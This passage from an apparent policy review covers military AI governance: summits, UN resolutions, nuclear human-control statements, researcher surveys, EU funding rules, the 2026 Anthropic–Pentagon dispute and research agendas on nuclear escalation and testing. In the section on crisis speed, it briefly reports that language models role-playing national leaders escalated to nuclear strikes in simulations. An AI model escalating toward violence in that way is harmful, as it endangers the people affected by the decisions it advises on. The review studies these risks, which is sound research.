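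### Resolutions and summits on other military uses

The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons. Governments discuss decision-support systems, intelligence and other military uses elsewhere, mainly at summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) and in the General Assembly.

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, participants issued a Call to Action that stressed compliance with national and international law. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including nuclear-armed France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended but did not endorse it (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*).

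The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. The declarations differ, so the lower number of signatories doesn't prove that governments have lost interest. But the United States had supported the 2024 text, and the later one is much less useful without its signature.

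The United States launched its own political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024. Its measures include legal reviews of military AI and oversight by senior officials.

Resolution 79/239, which the General Assembly passed easily on 24 December 2024, affirms that international law applies to military AI and encourages more discussion among governments, companies and researchers. It also led the secretary-general to ask states for their views, and 31 replied. Like the summit texts and the American declaration, it is not binding.

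CIGI's paper counts seven international initiatives devoted to military AI among the 13 it maps, so diplomats had taken up the subject by 2024. The count doesn't show that they pay more attention to military than to civilian AI, because the researchers were looking for military initiatives.

The paper also names some weaknesses. Critics of the 2023 summit text and the American declaration say neither defines "responsible" AI. Secrecy makes compliance hard to check, since an army is unlikely to let a rival inspect its targeting software. A government can also endorse a norm for the sake of its reputation without changing what its army does. The number of declarations and signatures is therefore a rather poor measure of how much governments have restrained military AI.

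### Human control of nuclear weapons

Su and colleagues (March 2025) found no international framework devoted to AI in nuclear weapons. They found several statements about keeping people in control, most of them part of wider efforts. The table lists section 1638 in addition to the statements they discuss.

| Statement | Date | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States | July 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment |
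| REAIM Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | The same | Political commitment |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | December 2024 | Actions that carry out a president's decision | Statement of policy in US law |

Biden and Xi, the American and Chinese presidents, met in Lima and stressed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was progress, because American officials had been urging China to make such a commitment. But the wording covers only the decision, and Saltini and colleagues expect nuclear forces to use AI mainly for warning and for drafting options. The commitment would still be met if a president ordered a launch because AI had wrongly reported an incoming attack.

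The 2022 wording covers this case better because it includes actions that inform a decision. But the promise is only of human "control and involvement", and an officer who glances at a screen is arguably involved. Su and colleagues want governments to discuss how much human control is needed and to agree to limit the kinds of AI they put into nuclear systems.

The history of the American declaration suggests that this will be difficult. Its February 2023 draft included the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons, but the version launched that November did not. A US official explained that, after consultations with allies, the subject seemed to need "much more discussion".

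Section 1638 is the only item in the table that a legislature enacted. It states Congress's policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that orders are authentic and the principle of positive human action. This gives officials a clear goal, but the section contains no penalty and no test that a particular system must pass. Congress could also change it in a later defence act without any other country's agreement.

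The General Assembly took up the subject separately in late 2025, when Mexico proposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 states voted for it and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia, which have by far the most nuclear weapons. The resolution put the subject on the UN's agenda, but it is not binding and does not limit what either country may build.

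All these texts leave out another danger that Su and colleagues describe. AI could help conventional missiles find and hit an enemy's mobile nuclear launchers. A government that feared losing its launchers might use its nuclear weapons early in a crisis, even if all countries had kept every promise listed in the table.

### How a mandate steers research

The UN scientific panel is the clearest example of an expert body whose mandate excludes military questions. Its members will therefore not assess evidence on targeting errors or false nuclear warnings.

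The effect on research is less certain, because the panel mainly reviews existing studies and does not fund much new research, even on civilian uses such as hospitals or schools. Its influence would come from pointing out gaps and giving researchers a reason to fill them, as the UN's climate panel has done. In 2015 governments invited the climate panel to report on global warming of 1.5°C, which few scientists had studied closely, and many teams then worked on the question in time for the panel's 2018 report. If the AI panel influences research in the same way, being barred from discussing military AI means it cannot create similar demand for research on that subject, but the panel is too new to test this.

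The EU AI Act also affects research by creating work on civilian systems. It doesn't restrict research on military AI, and it exempts most civilian research and development until a product reaches the market. But the 2026 amendments require the European Commission to ask standards bodies, without undue delay, to develop technical standards for the Act's rules on high-risk AI. Companies that sell high-risk systems must document them and show that they comply. Engineers therefore have a legal deadline for working out how to test hiring software, and are often paid to do it, but the Act creates no such demand for tests of targeting software.

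The law itself sets out those duties. The claim that military AI gets less testing as a result is again an inference and could be wrong. Armies have their own testing rules, and some civilian standards, such as those on training data quality, would probably be useful for military systems too.

There is better evidence that the separate military forums produce their own research. The Dutch foreign ministry set up the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, and an adviser to its secretariat co-wrote the CIGI paper. The German foreign office funded the study by Su and colleagues. So governments that keep military AI out of general AI rules may still fund research on it.

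The exemptions may therefore divide the experts more than they reduce their number. Suppose a language model invents sources when it summarises documents. The UN panel can examine the problem in a hospital but not in a military headquarters, where the same model might summarise intelligence reports. Arms control specialists can study the military use, but fewer of them know how language models fail. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which researchers dropped a military question because of a mandate like the panel's. Finding one would probably require interviews with panel members and funders, because databases don't record studies that nobody proposed.

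## Why researchers work on military AI or avoid it

Researchers can say in surveys which work they would turn down, which is one way to learn about studies that nobody proposed. The surveys so far suggest that most machine-learning researchers object to autonomous weapons but not to all military work. None seems to have included questions about studying the dangers of military AI, which many of the objectors might be glad to do. Lack of access to data and systems seems to be a bigger obstacle to that research than moral objections, although nobody has measured either.

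### What researchers say they would accept

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people approached in September and October 2019, 524 (17 per cent) replied. They rated their support for other researchers working on three military uses of AI, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

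The average was −1.3 for lethal autonomous weapons, −0.3 for surveillance and 0.5 for logistics. Respondents who opposed a use said how they would protest if their own employer took it up, for example by avoiding the project or complaining to a superior. The results predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, either of which could have changed opinions.

RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a survey of software engineers, not academic researchers. The 1,178 responses came from staff of large technology firms and defence contractors and from graduates of top computer science departments. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that the survey took place between December 2020 and April 2021, and that at least a third of respondents from three large software companies were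 uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

Most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, including auditing payments, planning supply routes and shooting down unmanned weapons, according to CSET's comparison of the study with its own earlier survey. But 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. They seem to object to machines killing people rather than to all use of force. Two Pentagon offices funded the study, according to its data plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*. That could have discouraged some of the Pentagon's sharpest critics from taking part, if they knew.

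In 2019, CSET surveyed 164 AI professionals at American companies. Of these, 38 per cent were positive about working on Pentagon projects and 40 per cent were neutral. The most attractive reasons to accept such work were interesting research and the chance to do good. Discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the technology was among the most common reasons to refuse.

No published survey conducted in 2025 or 2026 seems to cover AI researchers' views on military work. The newest results come from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), for which a team at University College London surveyed researchers in June and July 2024. The team asked how governments should change funding for different areas of AI. Respondents clearly favoured health care and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI.

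This is the closest any of the surveys comes to comparing military with civilian research, but it is ambiguous because someone who wants less money for military AI may want fewer weapons without wanting fewer studies of what weapons do.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked people what one thing worried them most about AI, and sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, none of them for weapons. "Geopolitics", which includes international conflict, accounts for 0.2 per cent of answers, or about seven people. More people than that must worry about military AI, because the sample answer for the largest category, malicious use, is a complaint about "armed forces".

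| Survey | Date of answers | Respondents | Usable replies | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at machine-learning conferences | 524 | 17% |
| CSET | 2019 | AI professionals at US companies | 164 | 1.4% |
| RAND | 2020–21 | Software engineers | 1,178 | 1.1% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | Authors of AI papers | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The UCL team gives a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The analysis included only 4,260 of the 99,516 people invited. RAND's response rate was 1.1 per cent, which implies about 107,000 invitations. If people with strong feelings about the Pentagon were more likely to reply, the survey results could be quite inaccurate.

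The four surveys also used different questions, so they cannot show a trend. But Morning Consult asked about change directly, and its *Tech Workers Take Another Look at Defense in Light of Layoffs* reported in February 2023 that 34 per cent of 441 American tech workers were more likely than a year before to consider military projects. As the title suggests, layoffs may explain this better than a change in views about war.

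Even a perfect survey would measure only whether researchers are willing to do military work, which can differ from whether they do it. An engineer who dislikes autonomous weapons may still improve an object detector that ends up in one, and an engineer who would happily work for an army may never be offered a job there. Finding out what people work on would require employment records, grants and publications, and secrecy would leave gaps in these as it does in paper counts.

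Employ protests are evidence of what people will do, but they don't reveal how many people object quietly. In 2018, staff protests made Google give up its part in Project Maven. In 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing a deal to put Google's models on classified military networks, according to Fortune, but the company went ahead. Current and former staff told the magazine that workers had lost much of their leverage. An employer can therefore take on more military work even if its employees' opinions stay the same.

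### Refusing to build and refusing to study

A researcher who would refuse to improve a target detector might be willing to measure how often it mistakes a bus for a military truck. None of the four surveys seems to have included a question about such work. The CSET survey comes closest, since respondents who felt positive about Pentagon projects considered the chance to influence the department a good reason to join them.

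Researchers who write about the choice disagree over how closely to work with the armed forces. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, a workshop paper from the Montreal institute Mila, urge colleagues to refuse military money and collaborations where they can. They argue that AI researchers are "implicated" in weapons even if they never design one, because military funders shape the field's agenda, companies turn its results into weapons, and researchers gain salaries, grants and status.

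They boycott military partners, but not military AI as a subject of study. They encourage critical studies of the power and values behind AI research, which scholars can often do from public records. They also accept that refusal is harder for some people than for others, because a doctoral student has less choice over funding than a professor. The choice may get harder, since Canada, for example, plans to raise defence-related research and development by 85 per cent and treats AI as a key sector.

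*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, co-written by a scholar at the US Army War College, recommends more contact between AI researchers and the military. According to the paper, AI researchers have been largely isolated from discussions of how to govern military AI, while armed forces worry that they lack AI expertise. General principles such as "human oversight" are of little help if nobody in those discussions knows, for example, how a model trained in forests performs in a desert.

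The case for contact with the army seems stronger for research that tests real systems, because the army usually controls them. But, as Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia fear, a researcher who reports the desert failure may simply help the army build a better weapon, and the army may not allow publication. The boycott hinders legal and historical work much less.

### Civilian-only funding in the European Union

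The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has funded only research with civilian applications, while a separate European Defence Fund pays for defence research. An AI laboratory that depends on Horizon grants therefore has a practical reason to work on hospital applications rather than weapons targeting, whatever its members think of weapons.

In January 2024 the European Commission proposed several options for its next research programme, due to start in 2028, including support for dual-use projects. Universities largely rejected that idea, according to Science|Business, a news service on research policy. The Commission went ahead anyway, and in July 2025 the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said the programme would be "open to dual use by default" (Greenacre, 2025, *Horizon Europe will be 'dual use by default,' Zaharieva says*). She called the division between civil and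 defence applications "very often artificial".

Members of the European Parliament disagree about a plan to fund defence-linked research. One, Lakos, welcomed the change after 40 years of purely civilian research. René Repasi, a Social Democrat, objected that military involvement brings limits on researchers from outside the EU, confidentiality rules and a lot of paperwork, according to Science|Business' *Plan to fund defence-linked research risks damaging openness, academic autonomy and simplification*. If he is right, the change could bring more researchers into military AI but make their results harder to publish.

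Universities have mostly asked for limits on defence research rather than an end to it. In *Clarifying and optimising civil, dual-use and defence R&I* (2026), CESAER, an association of technical universities, wants the main programme to keep its civil focus and more universities to take part in the Defence Fund. The Guild, another university group, would accept dual-use research as a carefully governed exception, according to ERA Portal Austria's *The Guild urges safeguards as FP10 opens to dual-use research* (2026).

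Since June 2026, smaller companies with dual-use technology, including AI, can apply to the European Innovation Council, part of the current programme, for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million. The council also opened a €100 million call for defence companies, through which an EU programme will buy shares in such firms for the first time, as EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reports. The money is for products, so it should mainly increase development research.

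The rules for 2028 are not final. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee backed a budget of €200 billion, up from the €175 billion the Commission had proposed (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*, 2026). Talks with member states had not started by then.

The EU has funded some research on the risks of military AI despite the civilian rule. Under the previous programme, which had the same rule, the European Research Council funded AutoNorms, a project in Denmark on how AI weapons change international norms on the use of force. The rule therefore explains why a Horizon laboratory does not build target detectors, but it explains less well why few people study their dangers.

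### Civil clauses in Germany and Japan's 2017 statement

Dozens of German universities have civil clauses, rules that commit them to research for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted one in 1986. Politicians have recently opposed such clauses, and Bavaria banned them at its state universities in 2024. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* defends them.

Most university clauses that limit research to peaceful purposes would presumably allow a study of civilian deaths from targeting errors. They might not allow a joint project with the army to obtain the data, so a clause could make research on the risks of military AI harder without forbidding it. Nobody seems to have compared the research output of universities with and without clauses. Such a comparison would have to account for existing differences, because universities with little interest in military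 work are probably more likely to adopt a clause.

In a March 2017 statement, the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, reaffirmed declarations from 1950 and 1967 against research for war. It also criticised the defence ministry's grant programme, started in 2015, for giving officials too much influence over the research, and asked universities to review projects with possible military uses.

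The statement was not binding, and its effect is hard to isolate. University applications to the programme fell sharply in its early years, but the largest fall came in 2016, before the statement. Unease among scientists may have led to both the statement and the fall in applications. In 2022 the council's president wrote that it had become difficult to separate dual-use research from other research.

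### Clearances and access to data

Researchers who want to study military AI and have the money still face barriers. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. Only a quarter of the UCL respondents who named a country worked there, so most of the field probably could not get access to a classified American system. Researchers with a clearance usually have to let the government review related work before they publish it, which is a serious drawback in a profession that hires and promotes people for their papers.

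Data can be scarce within the defence sector too. The European researchers who compared target detectors had little military footage, even though their team included defence firms. Academics outside the sector would usually have less. Without footage from the places where an army uses a detector, nobody can reliably estimate its error rate there.

Governments may lack independent testers as well. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a September 2026 survey of national security practitioners by the think tank IST, one respondent complained that policymakers depend on industry and have "no independent capacity for evaluation". A single comment is weak evidence, but it comes from someone closer to the systems than most academics are.

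These barriers affect technical research much more than legal or ethical research. An engineer needs a clearance to test a secret targeting model, but a lawyer can analyse a published weapons policy without one. This may partly explain why so much open work on autonomous weapons is about law or ethics.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies face similar choices. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They later fell out over Claude's permitted uses. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

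In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set Anthropic a deadline to give way or lose its contract. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds.

In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block national security work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic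 a supply chain risk*.

By mid-October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse still expected the court to agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

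In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic objected to only two uses of its models and was willing to sell them for others. The Pentagon could still get models from other companies, since OpenAI, xAI and Google all agreed to classified use for "any lawful purpose", according to Fortune.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the dispute has affected research. The ban could lead university teams with Pentagon contracts to stop using Claude in that work, and other companies may hesitate to set limits of their own. The dispute could also attract researchers to the subject, but studies that began in the spring of 2026 would only now be reaching journals.

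There is more evidence of public interest. Hundreds of employees at rival companies sided with Anthropic. When The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* appeared, 691 employees at Google and 96 at OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting the company. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* found in March 2026 that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. ARI, which advocates AI regulation, reported from a poll the same month that three-quarters of Americans supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

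These polls were taken during the dispute, so they can't show whether it changed people's minds. The nearest baseline is a Gallup survey from April and May 2025, in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that support rose to 53 per cent if another country was building them.

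ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) describes a poll taken on 25 February 2026, during the dispute, in which 49 per cent of respondents supported research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment, and 21 per cent favoured deployment. If everyone who favoured deployment also accepted research, 70 per cent accepted research on such weapons. This does not show a rise from Gallup's 39 per cent, because the ITIF poll offered a middle option and Gallup's question did not. The popularity of that option suggests that many people distinguish between researching a weapon and using it, but "research" here could mean building a prototype or finding out how it fails.

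## Research agendas on military and nuclear AI

A research agenda lists the questions its writers think researchers should answer next. It gives expert judgement about what is still unknown, information that paper counts, budgets and surveys of researchers cannot provide. It is weaker evidence that a subject is neglected, because people who write agendas often hope to do the work themselves, and few would conclude that their subject has had enough study. A busy field can also produce a long list of questions, because people who study a problem for years keep finding more to ask.

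Six publications and projects set out questions on military or nuclear AI. Most are policy reports or position papers, so readers must infer many of the research questions from the recommendations. They agree most clearly that governments need better ways to test military AI and that nobody knows enough about how much control people keep when they rely on it. Researchers have since begun to study both problems, but the most important tests need data that only governments hold.

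Four of the six research agendas come from American institutions, and the others come from Britain and Sweden. The UN's disarmament research institute and the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain work with a wider range of governments, which may have different priorities. A country without nuclear weapons, for example, might care more about the targeting software its neighbours buy than about American warning satellites.

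### Six routes to nuclear escalation

In a book chapter written at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke ask whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They say researchers on global catastrophes had paid little attention to near-future military AI and had mostly worried about much more capable systems built outside the armed forces.

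The chapter finds that swarms of small autonomous drones are unlikely to cause a million deaths soon. It cites an estimate by Anthony Aguirre that a swarm could kill or injure 100,000 people for about $40 million. The estimate assumes drones at $100 each, doubles the number because half would fail, and doubles the cost again to pay for delivery. Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could get enough drones, partly because a 2019 forecast expected the world to buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. That forecast has proved far too low, since Ukraine now makes small drones by the million. This gives researchers good reason to recheck the chapter's conclusion on swarms, as the chapter itself recommended.

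Maas and colleagues think AI is more likely to contribute to a catastrophe through nuclear weapons, and they describe six ways it could happen.

| Use or effect of AI | How it could lead to nuclear use |
|---|---|
| AI authorises launches or chooses targets | A false alarm or a chain of small faults starts an attack |
| AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders think it will | Leaders rush a decision on poor information |
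| AI runs systems near the nuclear forces, such as power grids | A failure spreads to the nuclear forces |
| AI spreads false information | Leaders misread a rival, or a third party provokes two states into fighting |
| AI helps hackers attack nuclear command networks | A state loses control of a weapon or mistakes the hack for the start of a war |
| AI helps find hidden weapons, such as missile submarines | One state sees a chance to strike first, or its rival fears that it will |

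The chapter also distinguishes between kinds of escalation. In intentional escalation, a state attacks because it expects to gain. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on wrong information. In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two others against each other, and in accidental escalation, weapons go off without a properly informed decision. Each kind calls for a different sort of study. Experiments can show how people interpret an uncertain warning, but they are little help in estimating whether underwater drones could find a submarine.

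Singer complains that scholars study machines that decide to launch nuclear weapons. Only the top row of the table describes such machines, and Maas and colleagues say few states seem interested in building them. The dangers in the other five rows would remain even if every government kept its promise to leave the launch decision to people. Singer's own worry, that AI will push leaders into war, is close to the danger in the second row.

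The chapter ends with broad research questions. Those for defence scholars are about how reliable military AI is, whether people can understand its outputs, and how easily an enemy can fool it. Those for nuclear scholars are about how AI might affect the taboo against using nuclear weapons, and whether governments could extend that taboo to AI in nuclear forces. These topics are sensible, but the chapter does not rank them or give a method for studying them.

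### Early warning and trust in machine advice

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 discussion among more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. They named eight areas of nuclear work where AI could have a role and thought the danger varied greatly among them. The risk might be fairly low when AI is used in weapons research but extreme when it advises leaders.

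The participants saw arguments for and against using AI in early warning. AI that merges data from many sensors could make an accidental alarm more likely, but AI could also help analysts process intelligence better. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between systems.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recall that in September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and declared a false alarm, although procedure required him to report an attack. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, ask whether military AI systems can leave room for this kind of disobedience.

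Several of the agendas raise automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily, and researchers have begun to measure it in soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group had a more accurate view of what AI could do and was less prone to automation bias. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

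This is good news, since many people had assumed that armies' enthusiasm for AI would make soldiers trust it too much. But the paper points out that the danger may also come from decisions higher up, such as senior commanders adopting a flawed system for everyone, and suggests testing this with experiments on teams. Earlier evidence was less reassuring. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* cites two experiments from 2024 in which people put too much trust in AI advice about whether to kill. The studies had different kinds of participants, so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

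Nobody can recreate the fear of a real nuclear alert in a laboratory, so any of these experiments could give misleading results about Petrov's situation, but they are still much better than guessing.

In a background paper for the February discussion, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment raises a related problem for the Personnel Reliability Program, which the United States uses to vet people with nuclear duties. He notes public reports of people whose behaviour changed after they used AI, and thinks the programme will have to account for such changes as AI enters nuclear command. It would be useful to know whether an officer who consults an AI adviser every day for two years judges a warning differently from one who does not.

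Su and colleagues at SIPRI study human control as a policy question. They found that governments' statements on military AI repeatedly raise the same concerns, including reliability, accountability, human control and the ability to explain a system's output. Most of these apply to nuclear forces too, but Su and colleagues warn that adapting general measures to nuclear weapons will be difficult. An experiment could help governments decide how much human control is enough by measuring, for example, how often officers catch a false alarm when given two minutes and when given ten.

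### Time to decide in a crisis

AI could also change how fast a crisis moves. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion argued that delay can calm a nuclear crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk and leaders time to reconsider. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims for speed. Both could be right, since faster analysis might give a president more time to think if other officials did not use up the time saved.

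War games may be the best way to find out how AI decision-support tools perform under stress in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) reports that a workshop in April 2025 found an urgent need for games designed around AI in NC3. In October 2025, the institute published a scenario exercise that it had used in Washington that spring with more than 60 officials, technical experts and others.

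The project's second phase has four working groups, which cover competition between states, views of AI and NC3 from around the world, technical trends, and rules. In the summer of 2026, the institute's staff discussed emerging findings at a symposium run by US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*).

Research on escalation has concentrated on how language models behave when they play national leaders. In several simulations, models escalated, sometimes to nuclear strikes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this work to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control. Such tests are probably popular partly because they cost little to run and need no security clearance. They do not show how human leaders behave when a machine advises them, which is the institute's question.

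Fujimoto and Benz would go further and study how AI could help enemies cooperate. They suggest training models on feedback from groups with different interests, simulating negotiations between several parties, and eventually letting AI systems join networks of experts from rival countries. Scientists in such networks helped with nuclear arms control during the Cold War. Adding AI to them is the most speculative proposal in the six agendas, and it seems very doubtful that a government would trust an AI participant, especially one built by its rival.

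### Testing before use

The agendas agree most on testing. The Institute for Security and Technology found no credible framework for certifying AI in military systems, let alone in nuclear command, control, and communications. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists discussion described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. A model that passes a general test may therefore fail at a specific task that nuclear command requires. The participants wanted tests that cover false alarms, enemy deception, cybersecurity, and changes in performance over time. They also wanted to test the software and its human operators together, because a badly trained operator can still make a bad decision with a good model.

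*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* explains why ordinary weapons tests may miss such failures. Suppose engineers train a targeting model on images from many climates, including the tropics, but test it only in Europe. Each time they adjust the model to do better in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics. Nobody would notice the decline until the army used the model there.

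The paper also finds that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for a review after a substantial update to a weapon's software but doesn't define "substantial". Researchers could help by measuring how much a model can change before its old test results stop being reliable.

Nuclear warning systems would be especially hard to test, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a system checks its sensors once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check in a million. At 525,600 checks a year, it would raise a false alarm about every two years. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, testers would need about three million consecutive checks without a false alarm, assuming the checks are independent. At one check a minute, that would take nearly six years. Testers could use recorded or simulated data to go faster, but the result would then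 depend on how closely the data resembled a real crisis.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) covers agentic systems, which carry out several steps of a task with little supervision. It cites work on fuzz testing, which feeds a program many random or malformed inputs to make it fail, and a paper on why complete testing is impossible. It also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to regular safety reviews of nuclear power stations. The field can therefore borrow existing methods, though a power station's design changes much more slowly than an AI model's.

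The agendas disagree about which systems governments should test and which they should ban. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* would ban AI from nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and would either ban or tightly limit AI advice on nuclear strategy. It would also ban "AI generals" that give orders to soldiers. The Federation of American Scientists' list of policy options would rule out launch authority for AI but allow some decision-support tools within strict limits. Under these options, the government would start with less dangerous uses, such as maintenance, and require a new review before a tool moved into a more sensitive role.

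An advantage of a ban is that nobody would have to certify a system whose failures are hard to predict. But participants in the February discussion said that parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) already contain AI. Governments would need to test those parts whatever they decided about AI advice to presidents.

### Checking what rivals do

The Institute for Security and Technology uses "verification" mainly to mean checking that software works as intended, while Fujimoto and Benz use it mainly to mean checking that another country keeps an agreement.

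Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different arrangements of warheads, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off. AI software gives off no comparable signal, and an inspector who examined a model's internal numbers could not yet prove to everyone's satisfaction that it would never recommend an attack.

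They propose measuring computing power instead, since inspectors can count chips. They hypothesize that computing power correlates more closely with specific dangers in military AI than in AI generally. If research confirmed this, states could agree to limit computing power for military AI and monitor each other's use. The idea seems more promising for large planning models than for drones, because a detector small enough to run on a drone needs little computing power but can still help kill people.

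Fujimoto and Benz consider several objections about inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a formal inspection system, partly because so many companies and laboratories do biological work and most of that work also has peaceful uses. AI looks at least as hard to inspect for both reasons. Inspections could also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. That is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that the research is likely to succeed.

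AI could also help inspectors check agreements on nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists lists some kinds of verification support among the less dangerous uses that the government could try early. A mistake in this work would usually lead to a second look at a satellite image, which there would normally be time to take.

### Legal questions

The nuclear agendas cover law less than the literature on autonomous weapons does. One reason, according to Su and colleagues, is that requiring a nuclear AI system to follow the law of war would add little. Statements on military AI usually require armies to obey that law, but the International Committee of the Red Cross finds it "extremely doubtful" that anyone could use nuclear weapons lawfully. Su and colleagues also point out that contractors may use AI to make parts for nuclear forces, so awareness of the risks has to extend through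 the whole supply chain.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* raises a different legal question, about the status of civilian data centres that armies use. Under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Armies increasingly rent commercial data centres and use models that civilians built. It is unclear when a data centre that stores a hospital's records and also runs an army's targeting software becomes a lawful target, or what protection the engineers who work there would have. The paper recommends that governments settle this by treaty or shared norms.

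The answer matters to people outside the armed forces, including AI researchers who have never thought of their work as military.

### Questions that need secret data

The agendas rarely separate questions that any university could study from those that need access to secret systems. The table makes a rough division.

| Subject | What outsiders can study | What only governments are likely to have |
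|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Detection methods on commercial or simulated data | Sensor recordings and real false alarms |
| Deference to machines | Experiments with civilians, cadets and retired officers | Records of how crews use real systems |
| Escalation | War games and history | Current war plans and crisis procedures |
| Testing | Test methods and public benchmarks | Results for systems in use |
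| Verification | Tamper-proof monitoring and chip counting | The models and data inside weapons |
| Law | Treaties, manuals and hypothetical cases | Secret legal reviews and details of attacks |

Some official material does reach the public. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command that the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction explains how the armed services test nuclear weapon systems and calculate their reliability. It treats NC3 as testable and quantifies the reliability of command procedures. Scholars can therefore discuss how the United States measures nuclear reliability and whether the same methods would suit software that learns, but they would need the classified results to say how reliable the system is.

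The Federation of American Scientists expects many nuclear uses of AI to be secret or to run on computers with no outside connection. It suggests new arrangements for developers, operators, national laboratories and independent evaluators to work together securely. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* proposes that a voluntary group of states agree on test standards and that each government run the tests with its own staff. This would keep weapons data secret, but other countries would have to trust each government's report of its own results.

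### Does research lag behind use?

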